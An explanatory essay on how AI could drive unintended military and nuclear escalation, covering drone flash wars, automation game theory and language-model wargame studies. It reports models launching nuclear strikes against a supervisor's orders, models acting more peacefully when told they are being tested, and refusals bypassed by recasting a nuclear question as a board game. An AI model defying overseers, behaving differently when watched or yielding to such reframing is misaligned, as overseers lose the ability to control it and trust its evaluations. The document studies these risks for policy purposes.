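Two rival governments' autonomous forces could fight a battle that neither government chose, even if the balance of power between them was steady. If their drones start exchanging fire, commanders may have less than a minute to change course, compared with the months a government usually has in an arms race.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

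A conflict escalates when it becomes more violent or spreads. Escalation is deliberate if a government intends it, as when it bombs a city to force a surrender. It is inadvertent if a government acts on purpose but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalation. For example, a navy protecting its convoys might sink a submarine without realising that it carried the enemy's nuclear missiles. Escalation is accidental if nobody in authority intended the act, as when a machine fails or an officer disobeys orders.

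*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) defines a situation as stable if countries have no need to start or escalate a war unless they do so deliberately. Autonomous forces could undermine this stability through accidents, such as a drone mistaking a fishing boat for a warship. They could also escalate a conflict inadvertently while working exactly as their designers intended, which better engineering alone would not prevent.

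### How an incident could become a battle

Suppose two countries, A and B, patrol a disputed strait with armed drones. Each has programmed its drones to defend themselves and one another without waiting for orders.

1. One of A's drones swerves to avoid a collision. B's software classes the manoeuvre as the start of an attack, and the nearest of B's drones fires.
2. A's drones return fire, aiming at the drone that fired and at others close enough to join in.
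3. B's software now detects several shots from different directions, treats the whole patrol as hostile and attacks it.
4. Both networks summon reinforcements and jam the enemy's radio signals, which also makes it harder for either side's commanders to order a halt.
5. The commanders learn that they have lost dozens of drones to enemy fire. Neither side knows how the fighting began, and each has records that seem to show the other attacking first.

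An exchange of fire grows if each reply is larger than the attack it answers, much as in Richardson's model of arms races. If each side answers every ten shots with nine, a single shot leads to about ten in total and the fighting dies out. If each side answers every ten with 15 and a reply takes five seconds, the twelfth reply comes a minute after the first shot and consists of about 130 shots. Human crews that needed five minutes to decide on a reply would not have fired back by then.

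Neither country could easily discover this problem in advance. Each can test its drones against simulated enemies, but the danger comes from how the drones interact with the rival's software, which is secret. A country could program its drones to reply with less force than they receive, but it would then lose more of them if the rival attacked on purpose.

### The 2010 flash crash

In May 2010 automated trading systems wiped about $1 trillion off the value of the American stock market in minutes. Falling prices led programs to sell, which pushed prices down further, though none of the programs' owners wanted a crash. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites the episode as a warning about automated nuclear systems.

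The market soon recovered from the crash, but countries might not recover so easily from a war that escalated in the same way. An automatic five-second pause in an important futures market helped to stop the fall. Exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades, and regulators introduced similar pauses, called circuit breakers, for individual shares. These measures work because every trader has to use an exchange and obey its rules. Two hostile forces have no common authority, so if one side pauses, the other may keep shooting, and losses such as a sunken ship can't be reversed afterwards.

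In another respect, the comparison with trading makes war look too fast. A sell order takes effect almost instantly, whereas drones have to fly to their targets and eventually run out of ammunition. A battle in the strait might therefore slow down by itself after a few minutes. The greater danger may be what the two governments do next, when each believes the other attacked. Cyberattacks are closer to trading in speed and would leave less time to reconsider.

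Rivals could agree on a partial substitute for circuit breakers. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It would give rivals a forum for sharing information about the systems they deploy. A more ambitious version could require both sides' drones to withdraw a fixed distance once either side had lost a certain number. Each government would need confidence that the other's drones would follow this rule, but would not need to see the rest of their code.

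### Why governments might delegate anyway

Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, described the attraction of operating at "machine speed", which lets an armed force act before its opponent can decide what to do. This attraction can lead two governments to automate even if both would prefer human control.

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to have a person approve every attack or to automate the decision. If only one automates, it gains 4 from being faster and the other loses 4. Automation also creates a risk of unintended battle. This risk lowers each state's payoff by 1 if one of them automates and by 3 if both do, since each automated force can trigger the other. The table shows the resulting payoffs, with A's first.

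| | B keeps human control | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human control | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| A automates | 3, −5 | −3, −3 |

A does better by automating whatever B does. Automating gives A 3 instead of 0 if B keeps people in control, and −3 instead of −5 if B automates too. The same is true for B, so both automate and end up with −3, although each would have got 0 if both had kept people in control.

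A state that only wants to be left alone may gain little from being faster. If the gain is 0.5 instead of 4, automating alone is worth −0.5, so each state will keep human control if it is sure the other will. But with these numbers, a state does better by automating once it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that its rival has automated. Governments would find it hard to reassure each other, because a drone that waits for a person's approval looks just like one that does not, and a software update may be enough to turn one into the other.

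The pressure is much weaker for nuclear weapons that can survive an attack, because a country that can still retaliate afterwards loses little by taking longer to decide. If a country gains nothing by being faster than its rival and loses nothing by being slower, human control is the better choice in this game whatever the rival does. Horowitz likewise expects states to take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are in their second-strike capability. He adds that armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control, and that leaders dislike giving up the power to stop a war from escalating. AI that detected a missile launch sooner could also give leaders more time to think.

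Automation in conventional war could affect nuclear decisions. A government might fear losing a fast conventional war before it could make a considered choice about its nuclear weapons. Horowitz warns that this fear could lead it to adopt a launch-on-warning policy, or to authorise local commanders to fire nuclear weapons without further orders.

### Automation as a threat

A side can still gain by automating first when the risk of unintended battle is higher. Suppose that when both sides automate, the risk lowers each side's payoff by 6 instead of 3. If A has already automated, B now does better by keeping human control, with a payoff of −5, than by automating too. A therefore gains by automating first and making sure that B knows. This is the game of Chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

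Schwartz and Horowitz apply the idea to nuclear threats. Such threats are hard to believe if the target can retaliate, but a computer doesn't take retaliation into account unless somebody programs it to. A leader could make the threat more believable by letting a machine decide whether to carry it out.

The closest precedent is the Soviet system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once someone had activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost its communications link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. Horowitz notes that people disagree about how the system functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

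The Soviet retaliation system Dead Hand was only partly automatic, since a person still had to take the final step. It may have made crises more stable, because leaders who are sure of retaliation after their deaths have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Lowther and McGiffin (2024) argue in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* that the United States should have its own AI-enabled command system, because they doubt a president would have time to decide accurately under attack.

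In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) are more worried that a government could use an automated threat to protect a conquest. They tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or aircraft against its troops there. In one version President Putin kept control of the decision to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

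| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Less support for defying the threat | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by 9 percentage points |
| An accidental launch seemed more likely | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear effect |

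The politicians' answers only partly fit the theory, because automation made the politicians more willing to back down without making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The effects were also modest. In the first experiment, 42 to 47 per cent of participants still supported defying the threat.

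The experiments did not test how hard it would be to make such a threat believable, because participants learned that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. A real leader would have to convince opponents that it was on and that he could not quietly switch it off. Most leaders would want to be able to switch it off, so opponents would have reason to suspect a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even some chance that the system is real could make the threat more effective. That is plausible, but automation would still be a less reliable way to win a crisis than the image of the steering wheel suggests.

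### False alarms and loss of control

A machine that no one can stop is dangerous if it makes a mistake. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the computer was wrong and reported a malfunction.

Suppose a warning system produces a convincing false alarm once every ten years, and officers catch 99 out of every 100. They will launch by mistake about once in a thousand years. If the system can launch without an officer, a mistaken launch will occur about once a decade, so the system would have to produce a hundred times fewer false alarms to be equally safe. Keeping an officer in place is not enough, because people tend to trust computers too much (automation bias). If officers catch only half of the false alarms, they will launch by mistake about every 20 years.

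AI may reduce false alarms of nuclear attack, but engineers have to train it on simulated attacks because they can't train it on real ones. Hackers could also try to deceive the system, perhaps to start a war between two of their enemies.

The risk of an accidental launch depends heavily on the trigger. Dead Hand checked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, which is hard to mistake for anything else. The imaginary Russian system would respond to missile launches or the deployment of strike aircraft, which are much easier to misread. A threat meant to keep NATO out of a conventional war needs an early trigger like this, so using automation for conquest is more likely to cause an accidental launch than using it only for retaliation. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) argues that AI should help the Pentagon understand how conflicts escalate, but that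 the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

### What nuclear states have promised

The United States, Britain and France stated in 2022 that people would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle. Russia, which inherited Dead Hand, has made no such promise. Governments have no agreed way to check one another's pledges, and a country could break its pledge without moving any missiles.

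*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024), published in War on the Rocks, argued that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient, but that misusing it could end the world. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) did not withdraw that argument, but reported that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as protecting nuclear command systems from cyberattack, but the priorities were intelligence analysis, planning and office work. Scharre and Depp welcomed China's agreement, which they had called for in 2024, as a valuable first step, and described progress among nuclear states as modest.

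This is mildly reassuring about launch decisions, but AI can influence a decision without making it. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces called AI "integral" to his command's data analysis, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions what human control means if leaders depend on AI-written assessments or need AI to keep up. It recommends that every nuclear state commission independent reviews of where its nuclear systems use AI and how that AI might fail.

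### How AI advice could distort human judgement

Accurate advice can also lead to bad decisions. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026) discusses "psychic numbing", the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults considered a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, but could end sooner by destroying a city with a nuclear weapon. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent among those told it would kill 2 million.

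Participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent, apparently because the larger strike made the smaller one look moderate.

An AI adviser could have the same effect by offering a president a longer list of options, even if it described each one correctly. It could also send officials reports faster than they could put them in context. Slovic and Lin imagine an AI system that correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official who interprets the movement as possible preparation for an attack. The survey is only indirect evidence, because it did not test AI advice and its participants were not leaders with expert advisers. But it does show that better information alone would not prevent this kind of mistake. Well-designed advice might help, for instance by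 always comparing nuclear options with the option of not using nuclear weapons.

### Autonomous forces and rules in late 2026

The pressure to automate is already much stronger for drones than for nuclear weapons. On 30 September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that could keep adapting (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The US Army is also setting up its own command for autonomous systems (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

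The new joint command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and want the command to begin operating by 1 October. They need legislation from Congress to establish it fully, but say the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act in time.

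Rapid adaptation makes sense against an enemy that keeps changing its tactics, but it leaves less time to test each new version of the software and makes it harder for a rival to predict how American drones will react. Many of these drones may still need a person's approval to fire, but a large fleet would make it easy to remove that requirement in a crisis.

International rules are developing more slowly. In November, the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva and failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the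 United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The parties instead decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a text. The two countries that opposed a treaty mandate have some of the strongest military reasons to want autonomous weapons. A rule requiring a person to approve each attack could prevent the kind of runaway battle described above, but a state that suspected its rival of cheating would still be tempted to automate. The American command will probably be operating before any binding rules are in force.

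## What simulated crises with people and language models show

Great powers have never fought each other with large autonomous forces, so researchers use wargames to study how such a crisis might unfold. In a wargame, players act as governments or commanders in an invented conflict. The players used to be people, but now they are often language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### What a wargame can establish

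A single run of a wargame can show that plausible decisions could lead to a disaster the players did not expect. In 1983 the American game Proud Prophet ended in a nuclear exchange and a ruined world. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), this outcome shocked the participants and helped to turn US policy away from the idea that governments could control nuclear escalation.

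Estimating how often a crisis would end in a particular way takes many runs of a game. RAND ran a game called Robot Insurgency only four times, each time with different players, who had to advise the US president about a huge cyberattack that turned out to come from uncontrolled AI agents. If the chance of war in each run of a game were 50 per cent, four runs would still all end without war one time in 16.

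Running a game more times would give a better estimate, but only for that game. The designers may have chosen a crisis that real governments would have avoided, and the players know that nobody will die. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) adds that games give players an unrealistic bias towards action. *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* (Heath, 2023) warns against using games about combat to answer political questions, such as how to deter an attack, because those questions require very different information.

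Comparisons between versions of a game are more reliable than the level of aggression in any one version. *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games that CSIS, a Washington research institute, ran in early 2023. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and CSIS gave different groups different information about a rival's use of AI. If groups with different information behave differently, the information is probably the cause, even if both groups are more warlike than real officials would be.

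### RAND's game with autonomous forces

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame about a conventional conflict between forces that used AI. Human players chose how much freedom to give their machines, which could then act faster than the players. This speed led to escalation that nobody intended.

The players also changed these settings to signal resolve. Giving machines more freedom for this purpose is like throwing away the steering wheel in the game of Chicken.

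Wong and colleagues concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an enemy expects a harsher response if it kills a crew. They also thought machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. The study was exploratory and can't establish how often machine speed would cause a war, but it shows that keeping people in charge of the settings may not be enough to prevent unintended escalation.

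### Early experiments with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five then-current language models lead invented countries. The models chose actions ranging from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another model worked out the consequences. The researchers scored how far the actions escalated the conflict. All five models escalated at first, some began arms races, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict, although peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones.

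*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Teams had two moves and 21 possible actions. The simulated teams agreed with the human teams on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest. How aggressive the simulated teams were depended on the model and on whether the researchers asked it to simulate a discussion among the players or just to state what the team would do. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background.

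A 2025 experiment tested 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that models took catastrophic actions without instruction, and in some cases launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk. All these models are now old, so the experiments are mainly useful as a comparison for later ones.

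### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a much more elaborate game in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had larger conventional forces, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

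A turn worked as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move.
2. Each announced an intention and chose an action, which could be different. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen.
3. The side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces.
4. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going one to three steps further than intended. Only the side responsible knew that this was an accident.

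The models chose among 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw a description of each action but not its position on the scale. A side that gained enough territory won outright. Four of the seven scenarios also had a deadline, at which the side with more territory won.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Times it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
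| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 2, both through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 1 |

The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than that of the other models. In games without a deadline, it usually held back and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, but in games with one, it attacked when it was about to lose. In one game, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as a bluff. GPT-5.2 then chose a series of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war.

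Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, which include signals and threats as well as strikes. Making credible threats did not make a model safer either. Opponents rated Claude's threats as highly credible about half the time, yet when Claude played against itself, the game went nuclear by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly. At most, models offered to return to the starting positions.

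The most widely reported result was that the models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as calling nuclear use "near-universal". But his count includes every action above a certain point on the scale, and two of those actions only threaten an attack on cities. Payne mentions three occasions on which a side made such a threat before anybody had used a nuclear weapon. If these were separate games in which nobody later used one, the true figure would be 81 per cent, which is still very high. His own university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), describes the 95 per cent as games with nuclear threats.

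### How the rules encouraged escalation

The game's rules explain part of this. Payne's hidden scale scores a major conventional assault at 80, a minor pullback at −25 and a limited nuclear strike at 450, and the side with the higher score gains territory in proportion to the gap. If one side launches an assault and the other pulls back, the gap is 105 in the attacker's favour. If the other side launches a limited nuclear strike instead, the gap is 370 in that side's favour. The models had no access to these scores, but they received the territory changes after every turn.

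In Payne's game, one side's gain was always the other's loss, and the two could not end the game by agreeing on a settlement. A partial concession therefore lost ground without ending the contest. There was nothing like a bargaining range, so it is unsurprising that nobody compromised. In the 1962 Cuban crisis, by contrast, Khrushchev ended the confrontation by withdrawing his missiles, and both countries survived.

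Another rule made nuclear use more attractive by rewarding the side that used a nuclear weapon first. A threat against cities had its full effect on territory only if somebody had already used a nuclear weapon, and otherwise counted as a much weaker threat. Payne wanted to preserve the difference between threatening and acting.

The models lost armed forces in a nuclear exchange, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. The deadlines made this worse, because a model that used a nuclear weapon on the last turn faced none of the later consequences that a government would. Some instructions also encouraged attack. In one scenario, both sides were told that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and that success required decisive nuclear action.

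These features do not explain everything, because the three models behaved very differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Comparisons like this are the strongest part of the study, but the effect of the deadlines is uncertain because Payne attached them to particular scenarios instead of running each scenario with and without a deadline.

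### Later experiments with different rules

League and Dawson tested whether AI players would escalate without such strong incentives. Their players led two nuclear powers with a border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were launched only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

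This suggests that the goal of the game causes much of the escalation. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers a rival explanation, that models are trained on a great deal of text about coercion and deterrence but much less about how crises calm down. League and Dawson acknowledge that they ran each version too few times to decide between the two. The explanations could both be true, since a model given a goal could still draw on its training text for ways to achieve it.

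Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models each advise a country on the last move of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. Launching a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and brought no retaliation or other penalty. Each model played 30 times in each situation and language. Several models, including GPT-5.2, launched almost every time, even when their country was already certain to win. Claude Opus 4.6, playing in English, launched in 90 per cent of runs when its country was losing but never when it was level or ahead.

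Small changes to the wording greatly affected how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched. It launched in 40 per cent of the English runs in which it was already winning, and in none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent kept the prompt in English, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs if told to do all its analysis in English, and in 37 per cent if told to do it in Japanese.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice on 151 written scenarios, about half of them on escalation. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but making nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent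 of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be realistic, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

The low rate of use offers limited reassurance because a crisis involves many choices. Payne's games involved about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. A rate of about 9 per cent per choice would produce Payne's figure of 95 per cent. An adviser that seems cautious in a single answer could still recommend a strike at some point in a long crisis.

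### Whether models behave the same outside a test

When a decision is presented as a game, a model may simply play to win. Touchent presented the decision to the models as a board game because several of them, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. The refusals show that a model that launches in a game will not do so in every other setting. But they are not a reliable safeguard, because describing the same decision as a game avoided them.

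Models may also behave better when told that their values are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He tried 32 combinations of conditions, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and repeated each ten times. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness fell from about 21 to 7, and it fell for all 20 models.

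The sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the models' choices. This was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, and civilian victims for 12 of them with it. The change occurred mostly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, with no clear overall increase in the weight they gave to civilian victims. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceptive, but a government that tested a model openly might see more peaceful advice than it would get in a crisis.

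### The missing comparison with people

Payne contrasts his models with human leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but those leaders faced real consequences. People do use nuclear weapons in wargames, as Proud Prophet showed, so a fair comparison needs people playing the same game as the models. Lamparth and colleagues made this comparison, with mixed results. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with their models' answers, partly because experts often disagree and the researchers would need to ask a great many of them. Without such a comparison, readers can't rule out that a high rate of nuclear use is due more to the game than to the models.

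### Findings that recur across designs

The clearest recurring result is that small changes in the situation can completely change a model's behaviour. Three of these studies included GPT-5.2.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long crisis, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One move, no retaliation, launching wins | 93–100% of runs |
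| Jensen and colleagues | Advice on a written scenario | Under 2% of answers |

Payne's figures include threats against cities, and a game gives a model many more chances to choose to use nuclear weapons than a single question does. Those differences are too small to explain the whole range of results, so it makes little sense to call GPT-5.2 peaceful or aggressive without describing its task.

Newer models are sensitive to framing too. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) put eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, into a dispute between allies over Greenland. It measured how often they chose military posturing, economic pressure, hostile rhetoric or withdrawal from the alliance. All eight did so more often when the prompt encouraged them to think in terms of coercion.

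Models differ from one another in nearly every study, and the same model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government could get opposite advice by asking twice, and a rival would have trouble predicting which advice it received.

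When models have milder options, they seldom choose all-out nuclear war. Payne saw only one deliberate case in 21 games. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes other simulations in which nuclear strikes usually stayed limited. Stalemate was common in those simulations, whereas most of Payne's games ended in outright victory. The rarity of all-out war is mildly encouraging, but a limited strike by one country could still lead the other's human leaders to launch an all-out nuclear attack.

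The experiments do not consistently find that models are eager to use nuclear weapons, because the results depend too much on the rules of each game. They also do not show how an AI adviser would affect human leaders, since the models mostly made the decisions themselves or answered isolated questions. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should use wargames run with language models to guide military plans or crisis decisions without separate, checkable evidence that this is safe. He would use the games to look for failures in AI systems that might influence decisions. That is sensible, provided governments do not conclude that a model is safe because it passes.

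## Small groups, third parties and AI systems as sources of war

Payne's simulated crises had two players, as do most models of deterrence and arms racing that researchers apply to AI. But there are nine nuclear powers, and AI may give many smaller actors the means to do great harm. Another actor can cause a war between two governments that have excellent reasons not to fight each other.

### More than two rivals

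A group of n powers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of possible enemies, so two powers make one pair and nine make 36. If every pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going to war each year, the yearly chance of at least one war would be 0.1 per cent with two powers and 3.5 per cent with nine. If cheap AI gave 30 actors the ability to devastate a country, there would be 435 pairs and the chance would be 35 per cent.

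Real pairs of countries differ, so these figures exaggerate the danger. Britain and France, for example, both have nuclear weapons but nothing to fight about. A country that attacks one rival also weakens itself against the others, a reason for caution that does not exist when there are only two powers.

A state with more than one rival finds it harder to arm without frightening anyone, because a force large enough to face two rivals at once looks excessive to each. India has this problem, since the missiles it builds with China in mind can also reach Pakistan.

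Having many actors also makes it harder to know whom to punish. If only two countries can carry out a certain kind of attack, the victim knows who did it, but if 30 can, an attacker may hope to escape blame and the victim may retaliate against the wrong country.

### Weapons in many hands

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that war between great powers will probably not be the greatest danger AI poses to national security. He worries more about individuals and small groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and about propaganda that sets societies against themselves. He calls this a guess, and it relies more on his argument that AI will not undo nuclear deterrence than on evidence about terrorism. He also accepts that nuclear powers could still fight over something both care about intensely, and such a war might kill more people than any terrorist could.

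Governments have reasons not to use biological weapons, because their enemies could retaliate and their own people could catch the disease. Individuals may not care about these risks. Fearon points out that if AI let anyone design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

Suppose each person able to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The risk then depends on how many such people there are.

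| People able to cause a catastrophe | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 million | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Nine governments would produce the same 63 per cent yearly risk only if each had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Deterrence can work quite well on nine governments because their leaders mostly want to stay alive and in power, but it cannot work on a million people if even one of them wants to die.

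Fearon's worry about propaganda is harder to quantify. He expects more of what social media has already done, which is to divide people and make them doubt that anyone is trustworthy. This would make it harder for a society to agree on anything, including how to control dangerous weapons. He considers it fanciful that an AI could persuade nearly everybody of whatever its owner wanted.

The United States and China share an interest in keeping such weapons away from small groups, much as the United States and the Soviet Union came to cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons. Fearon warns that biological weapons will be harder to control, because wide access to the underlying research has enormous benefits and forbidden work is hard to detect.

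### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest account of this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that a nuclear bomb needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In that world, no government could keep the method secret or confiscate all the glass. Sooner or later hundreds of people would each destroy a city, out of hatred, for money, or to see what would happen. Bostrom points out that nobody in 1933 knew nuclear weapons would be hard to make.

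His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world with three features:

- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- States have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital interests clash.
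- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The danger depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, only one such team in the world would have to succeed.

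Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which would be over 8,000 people today. Reducing their number would help little, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would need one willing user or many thousands to devastate civilisation. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning five orders of magnitude, halving the number of willing users prevents disaster in only about 6 per cent of cases.

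He therefore considers extremely effective policing and global enforcement. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He says such a system may be necessary if a sufficiently dangerous technology appears, but he also sees weighty arguments against it and does not say that governments should build it.

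Such policing could itself cause war. If one careless country could let loose a pandemic that killed billions, its neighbours would want a say in how it watched its citizens, and might use force if it refused. In 2001 the United States invaded Afghanistan because its government sheltered a terrorist group that had killed about 3,000 people. Bostrom also points out that the bloodiest wars have depended on states with strong control over their populations, so better domestic surveillance might make wars between states worse.

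### Objections about difficulty, defence and surveillance

The economist Robin Hanson says in the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that nobody has shown him data in which small groups become able to do increasing harm. He also warns against basing policy on unlikely extremes. The lack of such data is a fair reason to doubt that the danger is growing steadily, but it is weak evidence about the chance of a sudden discovery. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off.

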